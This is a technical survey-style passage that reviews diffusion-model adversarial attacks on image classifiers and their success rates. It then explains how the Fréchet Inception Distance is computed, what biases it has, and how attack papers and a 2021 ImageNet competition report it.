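*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) points out that the derivation also assumes a chosen target class. For an untargeted attack, Dai and colleagues instead lower the probability of the true class, and acknowledge that this departs from proper diffusion sampling. This change made images designed to fool ResNet-50 transfer better, raising their success rate on ResNet-152 from 20.5% to 52.0%, but lowered image quality.

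### Guidance while sampling from noise

AdvDiff starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the class $y$ as an input and once without it. The difference between the estimates,

$$v_y = \hat n(x_k, y) - \hat n(x_k),$$

shows how the class changes the picture, and the sampler exaggerates it by using $\hat n(x_k) + \omega v_y$ with $\omega > 1$. This standard technique, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture show $y$ more clearly. AdvDiff then adds $\sigma_k^2 s\,\nabla \log f_t(x_{k-1})$, where $s$ is the strength of the adversarial guidance. When the picture is finished, it uses the classifier's gradient on that picture to adjust the starting noise and begins again, for five passes on ImageNet.

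Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues apply the classifier to the noisy image itself. They find that guidance has little effect in the early steps, when the classifier can't recognise anything.

Adversarial training on AdvDiff images gives limited protection against the attack. Training an MNIST classifier on 1,000 of these images per class raised its accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 32.0%. Training on PGD images raised it only to 13.5%.

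*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) keeps the same per-step guidance and adds an optional reference photograph. It maps the regions that the classifier relies on most to recognize the photograph. At each step, it adds the amount of noise appropriate to that step to the photograph and blends the result into the sample, giving it the most weight in those regions. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, against 49.7% for AdvDiff. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the averages were 50.9% and 43.7%, but about 70% of that difference came from two of the nine classifiers, both MLP-Mixers.

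Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found in *NatADiff* that images generated with and without this kind of guidance differed by only a faint perturbation. They attribute this to ordinary classifiers making mistakes on images extremely close to natural ones. The diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural images, the classifier's gradient pulls it towards class $t$, and the easiest way to satisfy both is a normal picture with a little adversarial noise. The result is much like a bounded perturbation, even though the attack doesn't limit the size of the change.

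They make two main changes. The first is to average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture, because small shifts, rotations and crops tend to disrupt faint perturbations. The second is to ask the diffusion model for a picture with features of both classes. Let $v_{y \cap t}$ be the difference in the noise estimate produced by a prompt that names both, such as "banana and burger". The sampler then uses

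$$\hat n(x_k) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y + \mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap t}$$

along with the classifier's gradient. The weight $\mu$ starts at 0.2, and $\rho$ is the strength of the two-class guidance. The idea comes from photographs that many classifiers get wrong without any attack, which often contain cues associated with another class. For instance, a classifier that relies on water to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand.

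The untargeted version of NatADiff, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, fooled eight other classifiers 64% of the time on average. AdvDiff's guidance, with target classes chosen in the same way, averaged 39%. Each NatADiff image took about 103 seconds to generate.

Some of these successes may have little to do with the attack. An image counts as a success if the classifier's prediction differs from the class in the prompt, even if the generator, Stable Diffusion, failed to depict that class. With random target classes, AdvDiff's guidance transferred between 31% and 35% of the time on average, whichever of three surrogate classifiers supplied the gradient. That is surprisingly high and steady for a faint perturbation. PGD's perturbations, made against ResNet-50, fooled the other classifiers only 7% of the time.

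A likely explanation is that classifiers disagree with the prompt on many Stable Diffusion images even without guidance. Dai and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes, and their targeted images fooled Inception-v3 only 14.9% of the time. Collins and colleagues' clean baseline, an error rate of 5.7%, comes from photographs, so it doesn't show how many of the generated images would have counted as successes without guidance.

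### Inverting a photograph and editing its latent code

Another group of attacks starts from a photograph and finds a noisy latent code from which the diffusion model would reproduce it. These attacks use DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding fresh noise, which makes each step deterministic and approximately reversible. Stopping the inversion early preserves more of the photograph, because the code still contains its layout.

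*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) uses this approach in an attack called DiffAttack. The attack adjusts the code to fool a surrogate classifier and also disrupts the diffusion model's cross-attention maps, which link words in the prompt to parts of the picture. If the model can no longer match the word "burger" to the burger, other networks may fail to recognise it too, so the diffusion model serves as a second surrogate. A constraint on self-attention, which links parts of the picture to one another, preserves the picture's structure.

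ACA departs further from the original image and can change the scene's content as well as its texture. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes it as PGD on Stable Diffusion's latent codes, constrained to stay on the manifold. APA first aligns the model with the photograph and then combines classifier gradients from several denoising steps. Its two versions, APA-SG and APA-GC, keep the layout but can leave visible artefacts, such as scribbles across a racetrack.

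These attacks can only produce variations of the photograph they start from, whereas AdvDiff and NatADiff can generate any scene. But it is easier to check whether an edited photograph's label has changed, because people can compare it with the original.

### Optimising in the autoencoder's latent space

*Latent Transfer Attack* leaves out the denoising process. It uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, encoding a photograph $x$ and adjusting the code $z$ to lower

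$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\ell\big(f(\tau(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),\,y\big)\big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\ 0\big).$$

$\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder, $\ell$ is the surrogate's classification loss, and $\tau$ randomly resizes and crops its input. The second term penalises pixel changes larger than $\varepsilon = 16/255$. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs the change to the code to suppress artefacts.

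With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack had an average success rate of 89.9% over nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. The best competing attack averaged 83.4% and DiffAttack 51.1%. The advantage was larger on the four transformers, at 86.5% against 72.8%. Against five defences, the attack succeeded an average of 70.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the best competitor.

The attack often exceeds its soft limit, which may explain part of its advantage. The reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness steps, which would be impossible if no pixel value changed by more than 16. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already produces a change of about 13. In a study, eight participants judged 19.0% of this attack's images to be unmodified originals, compared with 57.0% for DiffAttack and 91.5% for untouched photographs.

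### Querying the target classifier directly

Most of the attacks above either need the target's gradients or rely on images made against a surrogate transferring to the target. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does neither. The attack assumes that the attacker can submit images to the target classifier and see the probability it gives to each class.

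The attack inverts a photograph over the last 5 of 20 denoising steps, then alternates between denoising and changing the latent code. The product derivation calls for the classifier's gradient at each step, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from queries. Let $S(x)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to the most likely wrong class, after decoding the latent code $x$. Their most effective version tries $q$ random directions $u_i$ and computes

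$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\,\eta}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[S(x+\eta u_i) - S(x)\big]\,u_i.$$

A direction counts positively if it makes the wrong class more likely and negatively if it makes it less likely. The attack then moves every entry of the code by a fixed amount in the direction of the estimate's sign, much as FGSM does with pixels. No entry can change by more than 0.1 in each round of updates. There is one round before denoising begins and one after each of the five steps, so at 120 queries per round, the attack uses at most 720 queries per image.

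Chen and colleagues also add guidance from the diffusion model. At each step, one extra query identifies the runner-up class, the most likely class other than the original. The sampler then adds a multiple $s$ of the noise difference for that class, $\hat n(x_k, t) - \hat n(x_k)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla \log p(t \mid x_k) = \nabla \log p(x_k \mid t) - \nabla \log p(x_k),$$

and the noise difference is proportional to minus this gradient. The diffusion model can therefore steer towards class $t$ without any gradient from the target.

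A second kind of guidance keeps the original class but searches for a small change to the numerical form of the prompt that raises the wrong class's score. It requires up to 61 more queries per step.

They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with eleven ordinary classifiers and four adversarially trained ones. The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. For the transfer attacks, the accuracy is also averaged over different surrogates.

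| Attack | Queries per image | Ordinary classifiers | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 35.4% |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| APA-SG | 0 | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| Query-based | 360 | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| Query-based, prompt search | 665 | 15.4% | 10.4% |
| Query-based | 720 | 12.1% | 9.6% |
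| Query-based, runner-up guidance ($s = 2.5$) | 725 | 6.1% | 5.5% |

With 720 queries and no guidance, the attack reduced average accuracy to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack. APA-GC never queries the target, so the two attacks assume different kinds of access. With half the queries, the new attack was weaker than APA-GC on ordinary classifiers. Even with 720, it was slightly weaker on one of the eleven, the transformer Swin-B.

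Adversarial training gave little protection. At 720 queries, an ordinary Inception-v3 was right 5.3% of the time and three adversarially trained versions were right 7.0% to 10.1% of the time, so the defence may have helped a little. On average, the defended classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary ones, but this comparison is less fair because the two groups contain different networks.

The attack also did much better than Latent-HSJA, which uses only the target's decisions. Chen and colleagues adapted that method from GANs to their diffusion model and allowed it up to 7,200 queries per image. ResNet-50's accuracy was still 45.2%, compared with 20.8% after 360 queries of the new attack. Latent-HSJA's images lie so close to the decision boundary that many return to the original class when saved as ordinary 8-bit files.

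In a two-dimensional example, Chen and colleagues found that denoising kept pulling the sample back to its original class. The latent updates alone succeeded in 10 of 100 runs, and adding runner-up guidance raised this to 100. On photographs, guidance contributed less than the latent updates. ResNet-50's accuracy was 85.2% with guidance alone, 20.8% with the latent updates alone, and 14.2% with both.

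### How stronger guidance changes the label

The product of the two distributions explains why strong guidance tends to produce images of the wrong class. Suppose that $y$ is "burger" and $t$ is "banana", and that the diffusion model makes a plain burger 1,000 times more likely than a burger shaped like a banana. Suppose also that the classifier gives "banana" a probability of 0.001 for the plain burger and 0.5 for the hybrid. These numbers are invented. With $c = 1$, the plain burger is twice as likely as the hybrid under the product, since $1{,}000 \times 0.001$ is twice $0.5$. With $c = 2$, the hybrid is 250 times as likely as the plain burger.

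A third possibility is a plain burger with a faint adversarial pattern, to which an ordinary classifier might give a "banana" probability of 0.99. Collins and colleagues observed this shortcut. It no longer works if the classifier is robust to such patterns, and the hybrid is then the best way to raise the product. Zhang and colleagues saw this on MNIST. Samples drawn only to satisfy an adversarially trained classifier looked like clear digits of the target class, while samples drawn from the product of such a classifier factor and a distance term could show traces of both digits.

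The features that can make an image's label wrong also help the attack transfer to other networks. A faint pattern often exploits one network's quirks, but most networks will respond to something that looks like a banana. Collins and colleagues rely on this when they ask for both classes, and they intend $\mu$ to be small enough that people still see $y$. But whenever an attempt fails, their procedure raises both $\mu$ and the strength of the classifier's guidance, so the images that are hardest to make adversarial are steered most strongly towards the wrong class.

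Chen and colleagues acknowledge that runner-up guidance can introduce features of the competing class at high strengths, and FID rose in every version of the attack that used this guidance. They developed the prompt search to limit these changes, but it had little effect on image quality. For their strongest method, using the same queries for more latent updates reduced accuracy to 12.1%, compared with 15.4% with the prompt search.

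To measure how guidance affects realism on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues showed people an original photograph beside its adversarial version and asked which one a computer had modified. At $c = 5$, people wrongly chose the original 31.2% of the time, where indistinguishable images would give about 50%. At $c = 20$ this fell to 25.4%, while the attack's average success rate on other classifiers and defences rose from 51.6% to 59.6%. Stronger guidance therefore made the changes easier to notice, but the test did not measure whether people would have given the modified picture a different label.

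That second question affects the success rates. Chen and colleagues compare the classifier's prediction with the photograph's original label, and they assessed the images with automatic measures and selected examples instead of human labels. As with AT-GAN, the classifier may therefore have labelled some of the successes correctly.

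## What the Fréchet Inception Distance computes

FID compares two sets of images through the means and covariances of their Inception-v3 features, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. The formula comes from probability theory and is much older than GANs.

### Fréchet's distance between probability distributions

Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces FID to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet's 1957 paper on the distance between two probability distributions. Another distance named after Fréchet, from his 1906 thesis, compares curves.

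The 1957 distance between two distributions is defined by pairing a random number $X$ from one with a random number $Y$ from the other. $X$ and $Y$ might be independent, for example, or a large $X$ might always come with a large $Y$. Each way of pairing them gives an average squared gap between $X$ and $Y$, and the smallest possible average is the squared distance. Mathematicians now usually call this the squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

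If the means are $a$ and $a'$, the standard deviations are $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, and the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $r$, the average squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = (a-a')^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\sigma\sigma' r.$$

The pairing affects only $r$, so the best pairing is the one with the highest correlation. For two Gaussians (bell curves), $r$ can reach 1, because shifting and stretching one of them gives the other. The squared distance is then

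$$(a-a')^2 + (\sigma-\sigma')^2.$$

If $X$ is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $Y$ from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, the pairing with the smallest average squared gap is $Y = 0.5 + 1.2X$. The gap $Y - X$ is then $0.5 + 0.2X$, and its average square is $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$. If $X$ and $Y$ were independent, the average square would be $0.25 + 1 + 1.44 = 2.69$.

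In 1982, Dowson and Landau published the corresponding formula for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. FID uses this formula.

### The Inception Score

Before FID, researchers often judged GANs by the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016. It uses the class probabilities that the Inception classifier gives to generated images. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities for image $x$, and let $p(y)$ be their average over all the generated images. The score is

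$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\Big).$$

The Inception Score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With only two classes, cat and dog, a generator that made clear images of cats and dogs in equal numbers would score 2. A generator would score 1 if it made only cats, or if the classifier rated every image equally likely to be a cat or a dog. With 1,000 classes, the maximum score is 1,000.

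Heusel and colleagues objected that the Inception Score does not compare generated images with real ones. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, add that it ignores variety within a class. A generator that produced only one clear picture for each class could get the maximum score.

To compare FID with the Inception Score, Heusel and colleagues damaged CelebA faces by increasing amounts, using noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, and random black and white pixels. FID rose with every increase in damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or improved. Faces are a hard test for the Inception Score, since ImageNet has no class for them. Heusel and colleagues also describe FID as consistent with human judgement, but in these tests they compared it with the amount of damage, not with people's ratings.

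### Computing FID step by step

The calculation has five steps:

1. Resize every image to the input size of Inception-v3, which is 299 × 299 pixels in the standard version.
2. Run the classifier on each image and record the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer, just before the class scores. These are the image's Inception features.
3. Average the features over the set to get the mean $m$, a list of 2,048 numbers.
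4. Compute the covariance $C$, a 2,048 × 2,048 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and every other entry shows how two features vary together.
5. Do the same for the reference set to get $m_r$ and $C_r$, and combine the results:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_r - 2(C C_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The square root of a matrix is a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. Software doesn't have to compute the whole square root, because the root's trace equals the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $C C_r$. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some papers write the last term as $(C_r^{1/2} C\, C_r^{1/2})^{1/2}$ instead, which gives the same FID.

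If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, the formula is just the one-dimensional formula added up over all the features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \sum_{i=1}^{2048}\left[(m_i - m_{r,i})^2 + (\sigma_i - \sigma_{r,i})^2\right].$$

FID can also detect differences in the correlation between features, even when no single feature differs between the sets. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.6 in one set and −0.6 in the other. The traces of $C$ and $C_r$ add up to 4. The product $C C_r$ has 0.64 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so its square root has a trace of 1.6. The FID is therefore $4 - 2 \times 1.6 = 0.8$.

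Heusel and colleagues computed the reference statistics from all the training images and compared them with the statistics of 50,000 generated images. FID has no upper limit and no natural unit, so a score means little without others to compare it with. Heusel and colleagues' examples of GAN faces range from an FID of 500 down to 3. Chong and Forsyth measured 14.6 for an early GAN trained on small CelebA faces and 4.3 for StyleGAN on large portraits. These two scores aren't directly comparable because each GAN had its own reference set.

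### How resizing changes the score

The resizing method in the first step can change the FID even when the original images stay the same. For example, if a picture has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, halving its width by keeping every second column can produce solid black, while averaging neighbouring columns produces grey. Skipping pixels can create false patterns, called aliasing.

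*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes tests by Parmar and colleagues, who found that the resizing functions in common deep learning libraries often cause aliasing. FID programs also process images differently, so their scores can differ widely. Parmar and colleagues released a standard procedure and a library, Clean-FID. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) warns that inconsistent resizing can change FID regardless of the generator's quality.

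JPEG compression affects FID too. According to Wu, damaging the images further can sometimes improve the score. Two FIDs are therefore comparable only if both sets of images were resized and compressed in the same way and saved in the same file format. This may matter especially for adversarial images, because smoothing during resizing can remove part of a faint perturbation before Inception processes the image.

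### Different distributions can have an FID of zero

Very different distributions can share the same mean and covariance. Take a distribution that gives −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the same as for $N(0,1)$, so the formula gives

$$(0-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 0.$$

One distribution consists of two spikes, and the other is a smooth bell curve that peaks at 0, where the first has no probability mass.

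Fréchet's original distance would tell the two distributions apart. The best pairing matches every positive draw from the Gaussian with +1 and every negative draw with −1, which leaves an average squared gap of $2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.40. Wu explains the difference by citing a 1990 theorem by Gelbrich, which shows that the Gaussian formula never exceeds the true squared distance between any two distributions. A high FID, if estimated from enough images, therefore guarantees that the feature distributions are far apart, but they aren't necessarily close when the FID is low.

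The same problem exists in 2,048 dimensions. Berthet and colleagues show how to match any mean and covariance with a small number of points. They take the directions in which the features vary independently (the eigenvectors of the covariance) and place two points along each, on opposite sides of the mean. All the points are equally far from the mean, and directions with more variance get more of the probability. In one dimension, with $N(0,1)$ as the target, this gives the equal mix of −1 and +1. For Inception features, at most 4,096 points are needed to get an FID of exactly zero against any reference set, although there may be no images with exactly the required features.

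Heusel and colleagues explain that two distributions are equal only if they agree on the averages of a whole family of functions, such as all polynomials of the features, so a matching mean and covariance aren't enough. They used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons. A covariance of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and the third-order moments would have about 1.4 billion. They chose the Gaussian because it has the greatest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, and in that sense assumes the least beyond them.

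### Why small samples raise the score

Two random samples from the same distribution almost never have an FID of zero. Suppose someone draws two samples of 100 numbers each from $N(0,1)$. The squared difference between the sample means will be 0.02 on average, and the squared difference between the standard deviations will add about 0.01. The expected score is therefore about 0.03, even though the true distance is zero. The random differences can't cancel because squaring makes them all positive.

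The effect is much larger in 2,048 dimensions, mostly because of the covariance. If all 2,048 features were uncorrelated Gaussians with variance 1, and the reference statistics were exact, a sample of 50,000 from the same distribution would still score about 21 on average. Errors in the mean would contribute only 0.04 points, and errors in the covariance the rest.

Real Inception features give smaller errors, presumably because many of them vary less than this and are correlated. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error for seven ImageNet generators averaged 0.63 with 50,000 images and 3.59 with 10,000. The error is roughly proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images. Extrapolating to 1,000 images gives an error of about 36, but the rule is unreliable for such small samples.

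A sample of 1,000 images is also too small to give a covariance of full rank. Any 1,000 points can vary in at most 999 directions, just as two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, so the covariance has a rank of at most 999 instead of 2,048. In the other 1,049 or more directions, the estimated variance is exactly zero, even if the images are an ordinary random sample from the reference set. Berthet and colleagues say this causes numerical and statistical difficulties.

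A full-rank covariance requires more than 2,048 images, but a few thousand still leave a large error, so researchers usually use 10,000 or 50,000. Even 10,000 may not be enough. Berthet and colleagues compared a sample of real ImageNet pictures with a second real sample and with images from a diffusion model. FID reliably scored the second real sample as closer only when each sample had more than 10,000 images.

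### The error depends on the generator

If the error were the same for every generator, rankings would still be correct as long as everyone used the same number of images. Chong and Forsyth showed that it isn't. For a sample of $N$ generated images, the expected score is approximately

$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited images and $K$ depends on the generator. They trained two GANs with identical designs and found that one had the better FID at some sample sizes and the other at others.

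Suppose generator A has a true score of 6.0 and $K = 30{,}000$, and generator B has a true score of 6.5 and $K = 20{,}000$. With 10,000 images, A scores 9.0 and B scores 8.5, so B looks better. With 50,000 images, A scores 6.6 and B scores 6.9.

Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal this kind of error. When Chong and Forsyth computed StyleGAN's FID 50 times, with 50,000 new images each time, the standard deviation was only 0.04. The scores agree closely because they all have nearly the same error. Small samples also bias the Inception Score, but they make it too low rather than too high. Both biases make the generator look worse than it is.

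### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Chong and Forsyth's correction relies on FID being nearly linear in $1/N$. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID for 15 subsets of different sizes, the smallest with 5,000 images, and fit a line to the results. The line's value at $1/N = 0$ estimates $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$. For generator A, the line through 9.0 at 10,000 images and 6.6 at 50,000 reaches the true score of 6.0 at $1/N = 0$.

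They couldn't check the estimate against infinitely many images, so they used their lines to predict the FID for 100,000 images from a pool of 50,000. The predictions were very accurate. They also reduced the random variation by choosing the generator's latent codes from an evenly spread sequence instead of at random. This works only if the researcher controls the codes, but anyone with a large enough set of images can do the extrapolation.

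The correction isn't perfect, because the true relationship also includes smaller terms in $1/N^2$, $1/N^3$ and so on. Bińkowski and colleagues had already shown that no method can be unbiased for every distribution at a fixed sample size. The bias can still be made very small.

### The October 2026 result

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues worked out how many images an accurate FID requires, assuming that the features are exactly Gaussian, that their variances are bounded, and that the reference statistics are known. For a given accuracy and $d$ features, the number of images required grows as $d^2$ with the ordinary FID calculation, about $d^{3/2}$ with straight-line extrapolation, and about $d$ with their new method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD). They prove that no method can improve on RTD by more than a constant factor.

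The idea behind RTD, which they found with help from the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose we want to estimate the square of an unknown mean $m$. Squaring the average of $n$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$ gives $m^2 + \sigma^2/n$ on average, which is too high because the random error is squared too. Multiplying the average of half the measurements by the average of the other half gives exactly $m^2$ on average, because the errors in the two halves are independent.

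RTD applies this to the covariance. It makes a rough first estimate from some of the images, then writes the remaining correction to FID as a series of terms in which the error of that estimate appears as a factor two, three or more times. It estimates each factor in a term from a separate batch of images, so no batch's random error is multiplied by itself.

Chen and colleagues also improved extrapolation with a method they call VALE, which fits a curve instead of a line and gives more weight to the larger, less noisy subsets. The table shows the average error in FID for the seven ImageNet generators, using RTD on 300,000 images as the true value. The VALE column is for the version with one extra term, in $1/N^2$.

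| Images | Ordinary FID | Line extrapolation | VALE | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

RTD is the most accurate method with 50,000 images but useless with 10,000, probably because the first estimate is then too rough for the series to work. It also had the lowest error at 50,000 images when Chen and colleagues took the true value from line extrapolation or from the ordinary calculation on 300,000 images, rather than from RTD itself, which could favour it.

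For adversarial images, the more practical finding may be that VALE with 10,000 images is about as accurate as line extrapolation with 50,000, because some attacks are too slow to produce large sets. NatADiff, for example, takes about 103 seconds per image, so making 50,000 images one after another would take 60 days, and 10,000 would take 12. But these corrections only make FID a better estimate of the difference between two means and two covariances. Even with unlimited samples, the equal mix of −1 and +1 would score zero against $N(0,1)$.

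## How FID is reported for adversarial images

FID entered attack research along with GANs. It was already a standard score for GAN output, and researchers who turned GANs into attacks began to use it as evidence that the attack images looked natural.

### From a score for generators to a score for naturalness

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2019) give an early example in *AdvSPADE*. They attacked segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They started from SPADE, a GAN that turns a map of labelled regions into a photorealistic image, and added a loss that trains it to mislead the segmentation network. On Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.62 for ordinary SPADE images to 0.01 for AdvSPADE images.

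The AdvSPADE paper used overlap to measure whether an image fooled the network, crowd workers to check that it kept its meaning, and FID to measure whether it looked "realistic to humans". FID rose from 62.9 for SPADE to 67.3 for AdvSPADE on Cityscapes, and from 33.9 to 53.5 on ADE20K, which covers many kinds of scene. The paper calls the increase slight, which is fair for Cityscapes but not for ADE20K. Some of the ADE20K increase may come from shorter training, since AdvSPADE was trained for half as many passes through the data as the published SPADE model.

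Crowd workers preferred AdvSPADE's images, although SPADE had the better FID. When shown a label map with one image from each generator, they chose AdvSPADE's 75.2% of the time on ADE20K and 68.4% on Cityscapes. The question was which image suited the label map better, so it tested more than realism. The result was still early evidence that FID and human choices can rank generators in opposite orders.

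Software testers use FID with a different meaning. In *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2022) list "naturalness" among their criteria for adversarial images, define it as not being visibly very different from the original, and measure it with FID. They took the criterion from earlier work on testing neural networks. In this report's terms, they wanted to measure closeness to the original, but FID never compares an image with its own original.

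In their ImageNet results, a black-box attack that changed images by an $L_2$ norm of up to 52 had an FID of 0.05, while FGSM, with changes of up to 22, had an FID of 0.43. The black-box attack therefore counted as more natural despite its larger changes.

Khan and colleagues' FID scores are also on a very different scale from those in other papers. Their own attack scored 0.00009 on CIFAR-10, and the highest score in their comparison was 1.98. Their FGSM images could differ from the originals by up to 0.1 per pixel, or about 25 brightness steps. When Shen and colleagues applied FGSM to SPADE's street scenes with a limit of 8 brightness steps, FID rose by 19 points. Khan and colleagues probably used different features or a different scaling, so comparisons between their scores and those in other papers are unreliable.

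Ahmadieh and Karimian (July 2026) make a stronger claim for FID in *DiffAttack*, which is separate from the 2023 attack of the same name. They use a diffusion model to alter faces so that recognition systems identify them as someone else, and they say that they use FID to ensure that the faces remain within the "natural image manifold". But their training loss doesn't include FID, so FID can't ensure anything about the output. FID also scores a whole set of images, so it can't show whether a single face is on the manifold.

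Their FID was 27.58. Four of the five attacks they compared it with had better scores, between 22.58 and 26.10, and the fifth scored 38.73. They write that a lower FID indicates that the adversarial faces are indistinguishable in distribution from real ones. To support this, they would need to show that an equally large second set of real faces also scores about 27.58.

### Three kinds of reference set

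An FID depends as much on the reference set as on the attack. Attack papers use at least three kinds.

Some papers compute FID between the attacked images and the clean originals. An attack that changes nothing then scores exactly 0, and a faint perturbation scores close to 0. Both sets contain nearly the same pictures, so most of the small-sample error cancels out. The score measures how far the attack moved the set's statistics, but not whether the originals looked natural, which matters when a generator made them, as in Awad and colleagues' tests on detectors.

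For images made from scratch, the generator's training set is a more suitable reference, as in Heusel and colleagues' tests of GANs. The generator's FID is above 0 even without an attack, so the effect of the attack is the increase over that score. For AdvSPADE, the increase is 4.4 points on Cityscapes and 19.6 on ADE20K.

Other papers compare adversarial images with a collection that is neither the original images nor the generator's training set. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, which introduced DiffAttack in 2023, compares 1,000 attacked images with the ImageNet validation set. The 1,000 clean images have an FID of 57.8 against that set, though they would have an FID of 0 against themselves.

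Some papers don't make clear which reference set they used. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) list FID as a measure of whether people can see the changes, and test on 1,000 images from each dataset, but they don't name a reference set when describing their metrics. They decided against using FID to train their attack because it is noisy in small batches. A set of 1,000 is larger than a training batch but still small for FID. They report an improvement of 5.7 points over a rival attack, but how much that matters could depend heavily on the reference set.

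### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A 2021 competition included FID in its scoring. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, selected 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target classifiers labelled correctly, 15 from each class, and divided them into three sets of 5,000. Contestants submitted altered versions of the first set in Stage I and of the second in Stage II, which used three larger target classifiers. A computer scored both stages. In the final, the organisers ran the contestants' methods on the third set, which they had kept private, and paid people to judge the results.

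The machine score was

$$100 \times A \times \sqrt{1-\frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},\,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1-2(d-0.2)}.$$

$A$ is the attack success rate. The FID compares all submitted images with the clean test images. The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which compares a neural network's features for each altered image with those for its original. The organisers set values of $d$ below 0.2 to 0.2 and values above 0.7 to 0.7.

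The FID factor is 1 for an FID of 0, 0.87 for 50, 0.71 for 100 and 0 for 200 or more. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of images, with an FID of 50 and an LPIPS distance of 0.3. Its score is $100 \times 0.8 \times 0.87 \times 0.89$, or about 62. Halving the FID to 25 would raise the score by 8%, and so would increasing the success rate to 86.4%. Contestants therefore had good reason to accept a somewhat worse FID if it gained them a few more successes.

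The organisers added LPIPS mainly to stop people from submitting photographs they had found online. A contestant could have collected real photographs that classifiers often get wrong. These would have a high success rate, and their FID could be low because they are real and could cover the same subjects as the test images. FID would not detect that the photographs were unrelated to the test images, but LPIPS would, because it compares each submitted image with its original.

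The table shows the five teams with the highest final scores, ordered by Stage II machine score. Dividing the machine score by the success rate gives the combined effect of the FID and LPIPS factors, where 1 is the best value.

| Team | Stage II success | Stage II machine score | FID and LPIPS factors combined | Final human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 0.91 | 2,210 |
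| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 0.83 | 1,816 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 0.83 | 1,861 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 0.75 | 2,114 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 0.70 | 1,805 |

AdvRandom came first both by machine score and in the final. GoodAdv was fourth of these five by machine score but second in the final, and Advers dropped from second to fourth. The organisers attribute GoodAdv's result to the good visual quality of most of its images, but its combined FID and LPIPS factor was the second worst in the table.

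In the final, five people compared each successful image with its original. An image scored zero if most of them thought its meaning had changed. Otherwise, its score was their average quality rating. Advers fooled the classifiers on 95.5% of the private images, and its successful images averaged 1.9 points out of 5. AdvRandom's averaged 2.85, and its implied success rate was about 78%. AdvRandom's higher human ratings therefore outweighed its lower success rate.

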